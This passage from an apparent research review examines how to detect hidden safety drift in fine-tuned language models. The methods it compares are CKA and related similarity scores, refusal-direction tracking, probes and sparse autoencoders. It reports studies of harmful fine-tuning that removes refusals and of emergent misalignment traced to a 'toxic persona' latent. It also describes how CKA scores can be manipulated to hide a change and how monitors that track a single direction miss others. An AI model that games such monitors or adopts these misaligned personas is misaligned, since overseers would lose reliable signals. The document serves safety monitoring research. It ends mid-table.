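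PWCCA failed a different check because it was more sensitive to random variation between seeds than to large differences in depth. The PWCCA distance between layer 7 of one BERT model and layer 7 of a model with another seed was larger than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer in the first model.

Ding and colleagues turned these checks into a general test of whether a measure gives large distances when behavior differs and small ones when it doesn't. They used the model or layer with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference point and measured the distance from it to every other one in the set. They then calculated the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy. The table gives their Spearman correlations for language models, averaged over layers where they tested several.

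| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for sentiment (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
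| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA did best when layers differed, and PWCCA did best when components were missing. Procrustes always ranked first or second and had the highest average, so Ding and colleagues favored it.

The HANS row is the most relevant to hidden drift. It uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, which scored nearly the same on MNLI but differed on HANS. Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on MNLI sentences, but the distances between the models' representations still correlated with accuracy on HANS, so internal differences on familiar inputs gave some information about failures on other kinds of input.

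This result doesn't show that a similarity score can detect the change in practice. Ding and colleagues measured each model's distance from the one that did best on HANS, which a developer couldn't identify without already having the HANS results. They also compared sibling models, so a high correlation doesn't establish that the models that moved furthest from the original BERT were the ones that failed.

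The result also depended heavily on the layer. CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.658 at layer 7 but only 0.192 at layer 12, the last layer, so computing CKA there alone would have missed most of the signal. PWCCA's correlation at layer 12 was 0.574.

The last two rows come from the hardest benchmark. Ding and colleagues combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to make 100 smaller BERTs, then tested them on sentence pairs involving antonyms or numbers. No measure correlated strongly with accuracy, and on the numerical test the correlation was not statistically significant for most layers. In a parallel experiment with 100 image classifiers and 19 kinds of image corruption, the average correlations were 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA.

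Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, or that two sources of randomness are harder to separate than one. Only the first explanation would apply to a developer comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy, since both share the same pretraining and few fine-tuning runs produce as wide a spread in accuracy as the one on HANS.

### Combining all the layers

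AD-CKA, a newer measure proposed by Khandait and Gerken (2026) in *From Layers to Networks*, does better on the hardest benchmark. It compares whole networks instead of single layers. "AD" stands for alternating diffusion, a technique for combining several views of the same data. For each layer, the method converts the table of similarities between prompts into probabilities for a random walk between prompts, in which steps between similar prompts are more likely. It then multiplies the layers' tables together, so the walk is likely to get from one prompt to another only if it can pass through prompts that are similar at each layer in turn. Applying the CKA formula to the two networks' products gives the score.

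AD-CKA's Spearman correlation was 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the numerical test. Khandait and Gerken's table labels these figures as Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, but the two column labels appear to be swapped, because the figures for older measures in the same column match Ding and colleagues' Spearman values. The Kendall values would then be 0.29 and 0.14.

Even the higher rank correlation, 0.41, is modest, since the distances then account for about 17% of the variation in the models' accuracy rankings. At 0.20, they account for about 4%.

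The comparison also somewhat overstates AD-CKA's advantage, because AD-CKA uses all eight layers while the older measures' figures are averages over layers. In Ding and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, CKA at layer 6 has a correlation of 0.260 on the numerical test, higher than AD-CKA's 0.20. On the antonym test, no single layer reached 0.41 with Procrustes, CKA or PWCCA, and the best was PWCCA's 0.346. AD-CKA does have the real advantage of not requiring a choice of layer, since nobody would have known in advance to pick layer 6, but the improvement is smaller than the averages suggest.

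AD-CKA has done less well in other tests. Khandait and Gerken also tested whether similarity tracked differences in ordinary test accuracy between models that differ only in training seed. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, AD-CKA's correlation was 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, compared with −0.06 and 0.48 for ordinary CKA. On MNLI, AD-CKA's correlations were −0.09 and 0.02, below ordinary CKA's 0.18 and 0.22. Multiplying many tables also drives the product towards uniform probabilities, which erases the signal, so Khandait and Gerken use at most eight layers. Users still have to choose which layers to include when a model has dozens.

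### No measure wins everywhere

Those accuracy tests come from *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark of 24 measures on six tests across language, image and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language models overall but eighth for image models. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Ding and colleagues' preference for Procrustes over CKA therefore depends on the tests they chose. Klabunde and colleagues also found that rescaling activations to the same overall size before computing a Procrustes distance substantially changed which differences the distance detected.

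One ReSi test recreates the problem of variant B, in which a model relies on the wrong feature. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on data with artificial clues to the correct label. Depending on the group, the clues were right always, sometimes, or no more often than chance. They checked whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. A test score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. For an image network, CKA and Procrustes both scored 1.00. For BERT on SST-2, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes 0.43. The best results, 0.64, came from measures that compare each example's nearest neighbors.

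These were favorable conditions, because the test sentences contained the clues in random positions relative to the labels, so models' reliance on them could be detected. Khandait and Gerken report 0.99 for AD-CKA on the same test and 1.00 for ordinary CKA with a nonlinear measure of similarity between examples. The weakness may therefore lie more in linear CKA than in similarity scores generally.

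### How CKA can mislead

A low CKA score can come from a change that has no effect on behavior. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving one or more points in a copy of a set of activations far enough in a single direction can bring the CKA between the copy and the original close to zero. With 10,000 prompts whose activations vary equally in 100 directions, their formula implies that moving one typical prompt's activation very far would reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.001.

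One experiment used an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures. Shifting the activations for all the pictures of one class away from the boundaries between classes lowered CKA, a similarity score, almost to 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for a single picture also lowered the score greatly, but the shift had to be much larger.

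Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA scores they had chosen. Starting from an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy, they made one version with higher similarity between all its layers and another with lower similarity, and these versions had accuracies of 85.5% and 85.4%. They also arranged the scores so that a plot of them resembled a goblin or a Christmas tree. These scores compared layers within one network, not two versions of a model, but a developer who wanted to conceal a fine-tuning change could try adding CKA to the training objective in the same way. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and being particularly cautious when nobody knows how a model was trained.

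Small sets of prompts inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 as the number of units grows relative to the number of prompts, even for unrelated random data. For independent noise, the expected score is roughly p / (p + n), where p is the number of units and n is the number of prompts. Two 4,096-unit layers filled with noise would therefore score about 0.93 on 300 prompts. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary in fewer directions than noise does. A corrected version of CKA averages about 0 for unrelated data.

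Even an accurate CKA score is hard to interpret because, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out, its values have no intuitive meaning. The paper studies an alternative, model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. The result is in units of task performance, but the paper compared stitching with CKA only on image models.

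### Scores on fine-tuned language models

CKA separates related language models from unrelated ones very well. *AttnDiff* (2026) used it to trace a model's origin by comparing patterns in how models attend to tokens. Fine-tuned, pruned and merged descendants of Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.9937 with the original, compared with 0.1647 for models from other families. CCA and SVCCA gave the unrelated models higher scores, 0.3112 and 0.2419. CKA is useful for identifying a model because fine-tuning, pruning and merging barely change the score, but for the same reason, a search for harmful fine-tuning would have to rely on differences of less than 0.01.

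Some ordinary fine-tuning runs change activations enough to lower a similarity score. *SliceFine* (2025) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare activations before and after fine-tuning on six language tasks, varying how many dimensions training could adjust. In the final layer, CKA stayed high for two paraphrase-recognition tasks. For sentiment classification and judging whether sentences are grammatical, it fell as the number of adjustable dimensions grew, especially in the upper layers. A drop in CKA may therefore reflect only how much a harmless task required the model to adapt.

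The size of a drop in similarity is also a poor guide to its consequences. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared the original Llama-3-8B with versions that had been trained further. Versions with lower final-layer CKA tended to predict held-out text worse, but the rank correlation was only 0.35. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, translation and question answering. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers also corrupted components to estimate which mattered most for each task. These components were often outside the layers whose attention patterns changed most.

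Comparing scores on two sets of prompts makes a drop easier to interpret. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) calculates, for each layer,

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts),

using 300 prompts of each kind. A ratio above 1 means that fine-tuning changed the layer's handling of harmful requests more than its handling of ordinary instructions. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. Some early layers had ratios as high as 2.21, but CKA had fallen there by less than 0.035, and the paper treats those ratios as noise. The harmless prompts act as a control for general drift, which a single score lacks. The ratio still doesn't reveal whether the model became more or less willing to comply with harmful requests, because CKA measures how much activations changed but not in which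 direction.

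## Do directions tied to refusal and other safety traits move?

Fine-tuning often moves the activations that control refusal, but how far they move is a poor guide to whether the model has become less safe. It matters more which way they move and whether later layers still respond to them. To find out, researchers track a particular direction, such as the one that separates harmful from harmless requests, instead of comparing whole activations.

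### Extracting a direction

Most of this work uses a recipe from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and token position, they then calculated

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

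Averaging removes most of what is particular to one prompt, and subtracting removes what the two groups share. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording, so r could represent something other than refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore chose among the candidate directions by testing how each one affected the model's behavior. Adding r to the activations for a harmless prompt should cause a refusal, and ablating r should prevent refusals of harmful prompts. Ablation replaces each activation h with h − r̂(r̂ᵀh), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

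Both interventions worked in all 13 open models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the ablation test on later models. Ablating the direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 92–99% to 2–6%, while ablating a random direction changed nothing.

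The same method works for character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted activations under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. When they fine-tuned models on data that brought out these traits, the shift in activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model displayed the trait afterwards. This is good evidence that the direction of drift is informative about behavior. But the traits were visible in the models' answers, so the correlation doesn't establish that a shift can reveal a trait that testing has missed.

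### Shifts, rotations and changes in readout

Fine-tuning can disrupt a refusal direction by shifting activations along it, rotating it, or making later layers stop using it. For example, consider a layer with two units. In the reference model, its average activation is (4, 0) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones, so the difference between them, r, is (4, 0). Later layers produce a refusal when the first number is above 2.

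| Model | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful average along old direction | Cosine between old and new directions | Refuses average harmful prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Activations shift | (1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Direction rotates and later layers adapt | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Later layers ignore the direction | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | No |

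Projecting the fine-tuned model's activations onto the old direction, r̂ᵀh, reveals the shift. Both averages have moved by the same amount, so the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other to extract the direction again. Comparing the newly extracted direction with the old one does reveal the rotation. The rotation also changes the projection onto the old direction, but that change alone would wrongly suggest that the model had stopped refusing.

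Neither measurement detects later layers that ignore the direction, so an intervention is needed. Adding (4, 0) to the activation restores refusal in the model whose activations shifted, but has no effect in the model whose later layers ignore the first number. A model can also stop using the direction but keep refusing through another mechanism, in which case ablating the direction doesn't stop the refusals.

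Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use versions of the first two measurements that allow for several refusal directions at once. If the columns of B₀ are k perpendicular directions of length 1 from the reference model, ‖B₀ᵀh‖ measures how strongly an activation lies along them. If Bₜ holds the directions extracted again after fine-tuning, the rotation is

1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\* / k,

which is 0 when the two sets span the same space and 1 when they are at right angles. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 10 harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less, the directions rotated, and the model complied with more harmful requests. Since all of this happened together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the rotation.

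Harmful fine-tuning seems to affect the refusal direction more than chance would predict. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the weight update was 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random one. But a random direction accounts for only a tiny part of an update to a layer with thousands of dimensions, so most of the update was still in other directions.

### Rotation can accompany more or less refusal

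The refusal direction also rotates during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models and a Qwen model on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and re-extracted the direction as training went on. It rotated in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, with strong rotation in the layers near the output.

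Du and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing how far each activation lay along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the rotation and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. A stronger one preserved more safety but made the models worse at the tasks. They conclude that rotation is a key cause of the safety loss. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the penalty directly limits shifts along the old direction and may also restrain training in general, and either effect could have protected refusal.

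In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found that similar rotations can accompany opposite changes in safety. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. In others they used the same 500 prompts but trained the model to match the reference model's logits on them. The table gives averages over three task orders. Attack success is the share of 240 harmful requests that received a harmful answer, and the last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when they ablated the direction re-extracted from each model.

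| Model | Training | Cosine with original direction | Attack success | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (reference) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | None (refusals rose) |
| Mistral | Tasks and safety examples | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral | Tasks and logit matching | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama | None (reference) | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
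| Llama | Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama | Tasks and safety examples | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama | Tasks and logit matching | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

The two Mistral models with cosines of about 0.73 are the most dangerous and the safest in the table. In Llama, the direction rotated furthest in the version that complied with the fewest harmful requests. The cosine therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the model represents harmful requests, but not whether the model now refuses more of them.

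The Llama model trained on safety examples is the closest case here to a hidden internal change. It refused all 60 harmful prompts in the ablation test, compared with 97% for the reference model, so a test of refusals would have shown almost no difference. Its refusal direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but ablating that direction removed only 6% of the refusals, so the model had apparently come to refuse through a different mechanism.

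That route might still be a single direction, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted directions from only one layer, and a different layer or direction might account for the refusals. The extraction prompts may also have become less suitable. The harmless ones came from XSTest, and this Llama model wrongly refused about a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts no longer matched the contrast between refused and answered ones as closely. The higher refusal rate also means that the model's behavior had changed on harmless requests, though not on harmful ones.

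Other studies also suggest that looking for refusal in one fixed place can miss it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the extraction method finds the refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to have several refusal directions, found at different stages of training. In the final version of each of three models, four to six of these directions made the model refuse at least some harmless requests when added alone, and two or three of them each reduced compliance to below 10%. A monitor that tracks only one direction could miss a change in the others.

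### Guard models fine-tuned on harmless data

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied how far fine-tuning moves guard models' activations along directions related to safety. Guard models are language models that screen requests for harmful content before they reach another model. The team fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset with no deliberately harmful content.

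For each layer, they took 32 directions from the reference model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They defined safety drift as the average length of the change within those directions:

safety drift = average over prompts of ‖U(h′ − h)‖,

where h and h′ are the activations before and after fine-tuning and the rows of U are the 32 directions. The name promises more than the formula delivers. The method gives extra weight to the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, but most of the 32 directions describe how prompts vary within each group. And because the formula takes a length, it gives the same score to a shift toward refusal and an equal shift away from it.

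Safety drift was small halfway through the networks and large from about 65% of the depth onward. The table gives the results at the final layer.

| Guard model | Safety drift | CKA with reference | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 48.64 | 0.00 | 85% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 45.99 | 0.83 | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 17.21 | 0.83 | 35% | 5% |

These refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, so one answer changes a rate by five percentage points. They also rely on keyword searches, which suit guard models poorly. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying. Granite Guardian's result looks like a general breakdown, because its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical and all its outputs were ambiguous.

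The strongest evidence of harm comes from a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, in which attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. It rose on every benchmark, including from 14% to 27% on one and from 6.2% to 9.4% on another. Hossain and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on safety drift that gave more weight to some directions than others. The resulting model had almost the same drift as the one trained without the penalty (17.17 versus 17.21), but attack success was only 3.6%.

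Hossain and colleagues argue that measures of how activations relate to one another, including CKA and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, predict safety better than the size of the drift does. Their results only partly support this. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard had the same CKA, but after fine-tuning LlamaGuard-3 refused more and WildGuard refused less. WildGuard's refusals fell even though harmful and harmless prompts separated slightly better than before, relative to the spread within each group.

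The study shows that harmless training data can damage a guard model. WildGuard's behavior changed and a test with harmful prompts caught it, so this is not a case of hidden drift. A developer who checked only the new task would have missed the damage, as would one who approved WildGuard because it drifted less than the other two models. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that internal measures can give a warning before outputs change, but they compared the models only before and after training, so their results can't show whether the internals or the outputs changed first.

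### Limiting drift without preserving safety

If drift caused the loss of safety, holding activations close to their original values should prevent it. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its activations and the reference model's across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed near 35, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

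An activation can stay 35 units from its starting point while moving from one side of it to the other, because distance doesn't specify a direction. Lu and colleagues found the same with weights. When training penalized distance from the original weights, that distance went from 0.90 at step 60 to 0.88 at step 600, while harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

They also report that training on harmless sentiment data moved activations further than training on harmful data. Only the harmful run had the drift penalty, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of data causes more drift when training is unconstrained. The rise in harmful answers while drift stayed constant is better evidence, since it comes from a single run.

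Another of their experiments shows that constraining activations at one layer does not prevent later layers from undoing the effect. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples while keeping its activations on eight harmful prompts close to the reference model's at one chosen layer. With the constraint at layer 2, 76.8% of answers to other harmful requests were harmful, and with it at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% still were. The rate dropped sharply, to 5.8%, only when the constraint was at the final layer. A reviewer who measured drift at layer 30 on those eight prompts might therefore have approved a model that answered most harmful requests. The final-layer result also means that limiting drift can work if the limit applies to the right prompts at the point where the model computes its output.

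Lu and colleagues explain these results by the large number of different weight changes that can restore harmful behavior. In eight trials, they confined each update to a different random part of the weight space, and more than 65% of answers became harmful in every trial. The eight updates were almost perpendicular to one another, but they could still have pushed the activations in similar directions. Each update had the form BAᵀ, where A was random and fixed and B was trained. B determines which way the update pushes the layer's output, and two such updates are perpendicular whenever their A vectors are, even if their B vectors are identical.

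Large drift can also accompany training that makes a model safer. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked safety examples by how far the model's own answer was from the recommended one along the contrast between refusing and complying. The highest-ranked examples were mostly harmful requests that the model had been answering. With one top-ranked example added for every 100 task examples, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 13.7% of the time on average over seven tasks, compared with 59.2% for randomly chosen examples from the same dataset.

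Top-ranked examples also generally moved activations on harmful prompts further than bottom-ranked ones did. That makes sense, because a model has more to change when it learns to refuse requests it used to answer. The link between drift and safety is indirect, though, because Zhang and colleagues compared drift for top- and bottom-ranked examples but compared attack success for top-ranked and random ones. They also measured drift after compressing the activations to two dimensions.

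These studies give little reason to treat the size of a change as a measure of danger. The direction of the change is more informative, provided that researchers keep its sign and check its effect on behavior. If harmful prompts activate the refusal direction less strongly after fine-tuning, that is a specific reason to test refusals, while a large distance or a low cosine similarity is only a reason to look further.

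### Does a probe trained on the reference model still work?

Developers who use a probe to monitor a model's activations need to know whether to retrain the probe after each round of fine-tuning. An old probe can keep working even when fine-tuning rotates the model's internal representations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. It then applied the probes unchanged to instruction-trained versions of those models and to distilled versions, which were trained on another model's outputs.

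The study scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. The same probes lost almost no AUC on the later models, with changes between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the instruction-tuned models. Probes trained on the later models did slightly better than the original ones.

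A moderate rotation may lower a probe's AUC only slightly when the two groups are far apart. Suppose their averages differ by 4 units and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If fine-tuning rotates the difference between the averages until its cosine with the probe's direction is 0.8, the gap along that direction is still 3.2 units, and the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.988.

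The old alarm threshold can stop working even if AUC stays stable, because AUC depends only on how the prompts rank against one another. In the two-unit example, the shift lowered every activation by 3 along the refusal direction. The ranking stayed the same, but an alarm set at 2 would no longer have gone off for the average harmful prompt. After fine-tuning, a developer should therefore check the probe's false alarms and misses at the threshold in use.

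How well a probe works after further training also depends on the token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes trained on base models could still recover information about a text after further training. The probes worked almost as well as before at the text tokens, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Many of the scores at the text tokens were already at their maximum, so the main evidence there comes from short chats, where the largest loss was 0.16 standard deviations of separation. Even new probes, trained on the later models, recovered less at that final position in four of six model families.

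An accurate probe can therefore give false reassurance. It may correctly detect that a model represents a request as harmful even though later layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. WildGuard may be an example, since its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning had nearly doubled the attack success rate.

Steering can test whether the old direction still affects behavior. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* took the refusal direction from the original Llama-2-7B chat model and built it into one layer of a version fine-tuned on medical data. The success score of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string to a harmful request, fell from 31 to 4, so the medical model's later layers evidently still responded to the old direction. On another set of adversarial prompts, attack success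 rose from 1.4% to 2.8%, so a direction that still works against one attack may not help against all others.

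## What do sparse autoencoders show before and after fine-tuning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands or millions of candidate directions, many of which people can label. Comparing two models with an SAE can therefore reveal a change that nobody expected, whereas tracking a refusal direction requires deciding in advance to look for refusal. OpenAI researchers used an SAE to trace broad misalignment in GPT-4o to a few directions. But a small change in the model can cause a large change in the SAE's output, and an SAE trained on the original model may have no direction for something that fine-tuning added.

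### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of numbers z, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to rebuild h:

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each latent i has a fixed direction dᵢ, and zᵢ measures how active the latent is. The encoder subtracts the offset b and the decoder adds it back. W and c are the encoder's weights and constants, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The number of latents, m, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in h.

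Researchers train the SAE on one model's activations so that the reconstruction ĥ stays close to the original activation h with only a few latents active at a time. This sparsity encourages each latent to stand for one concept. Some SAEs achieve sparsity through a training penalty on the sum of the latent values zᵢ. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs set a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

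The simplest way to compare the two models is to train an SAE on the reference model, freeze it, and pass both models' activations through it. Each latent then has the same direction for both models, so researchers can subtract its average activation in one from its average in the other. If each model had its own SAE, latent 500 in one might not correspond to latent 500 in the other.

### OpenAI's search through 2.1 million latents

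In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied this comparison to GPT-4o. Their TopK SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active at each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, and then used it on the chat model before and after fine-tuning. The search had four steps.

1. They took nine versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code or on obviously bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. For each latent, they calculated how much its average activation had changed from the original chat model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.
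2. They ranked the latents by their average increase over the nine models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn, at every token and with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Ten latents stood out at these strengths. Subtracting their directions from the fine-tuned models' activations also reduced misalignment.

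The strongest was latent #10, numbered by the rank of its increase in the second step. It was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in web text, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks in chats. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and the latent responded especially to those telling the model to play an unrestrained character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

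The ranking was useful for making a shortlist but a poor guide to which latents mattered most. None of the nine latents that increased more than the toxic persona latent made the final ten, which included one ranked 573rd.

Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad car advice would activate a toxic persona. Steering the original model toward that persona made the answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and those in almost all the good-advice datasets less probable. Training can therefore fit bad advice partly by amplifying a persona the model already has, which also brings out the persona's other behavior.

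The change in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to choose the latent, which makes the result less impressive. The latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, though some of these models gave misaligned answers, which were often barely coherent. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, which bears on whether internal drift can serve as an early warning.

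A developer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have 44 prompts that reveal it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the labels of the top 100 could have spotted them. The other six latents ranked between 316th and 795th or fell outside the top 1,000.

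This version replaced only the ranking. To test which latents cause misalignment, the researchers still needed prompts that bring it out and a grader that recognizes it. Without those, a developer would have a list of latents with suspicious labels but no direct way to test them.

### The largest change may not be the cause

Ranking latents by their increase also misses those that fine-tuning suppresses. OpenAI's later post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, applied the same search to the 1,000 latents that decreased most. The one with the largest decrease was normally most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding its direction back reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

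Many of the other suppressed latents that restored good behavior caused little bad behavior when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. A search that tested only whether a latent can cause misalignment would have missed them.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, selected latents by their estimated effect on an answer instead of their change between models. They collected 35 pairs of answers from one misaligned model, each pair containing an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. For an answer with log-loss L, which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable, the attribution of latent i is

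−(g·dᵢ)((h − h̄)·dᵢ),

where g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation h, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The score is high when the activation lies unusually far along dᵢ and moving along dᵢ makes the answer more probable. They ranked latents by the difference in this score between the misaligned and aligned answers.

More of the top 100 latents chosen by attribution changed behavior when steered than of the top 100 chosen by activation difference. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many unrelated things. But attribution requires examples of the bad behavior, so it is less useful for finding hidden failures than for explaining known ones.

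Blocking the selected latents during training tests their role more directly. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a search like OpenAI's on Llama-3.1-8B with a public SAE. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice or vulnerable code while penalizing changes that moved the chosen latents in the harmful direction. Across six domains, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. With much longer training, misalignment returned, apparently through other latents or layers. The chosen latents were therefore a main route to misalignment in these models but not the only one, so monitoring them alone could miss misalignment that arises through another route.

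### Why small shifts can look large

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by Ruhaan Chopra, used frozen SAEs to study ordinary fine-tuning. The reference model was Google's instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The SAEs came from Google's public Gemma Scope 2 collection, and the largest had 262,144 latents per layer. The table gives the average cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning, on held-out examples of each task.

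| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest value, but the table of results gives 0.557.)

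Chopra concludes that meaning changes substantially even when activations look stable, and argues that the change in the latents must reflect a real change in the model because the SAE was held fixed. The activations did change, but a fixed SAE can magnify a small difference in them.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, the first of which is always 10. The SAE's offset subtracts this constant. One latent activates when the second coordinate exceeds 1, and another when the third does.

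| | Before | After | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
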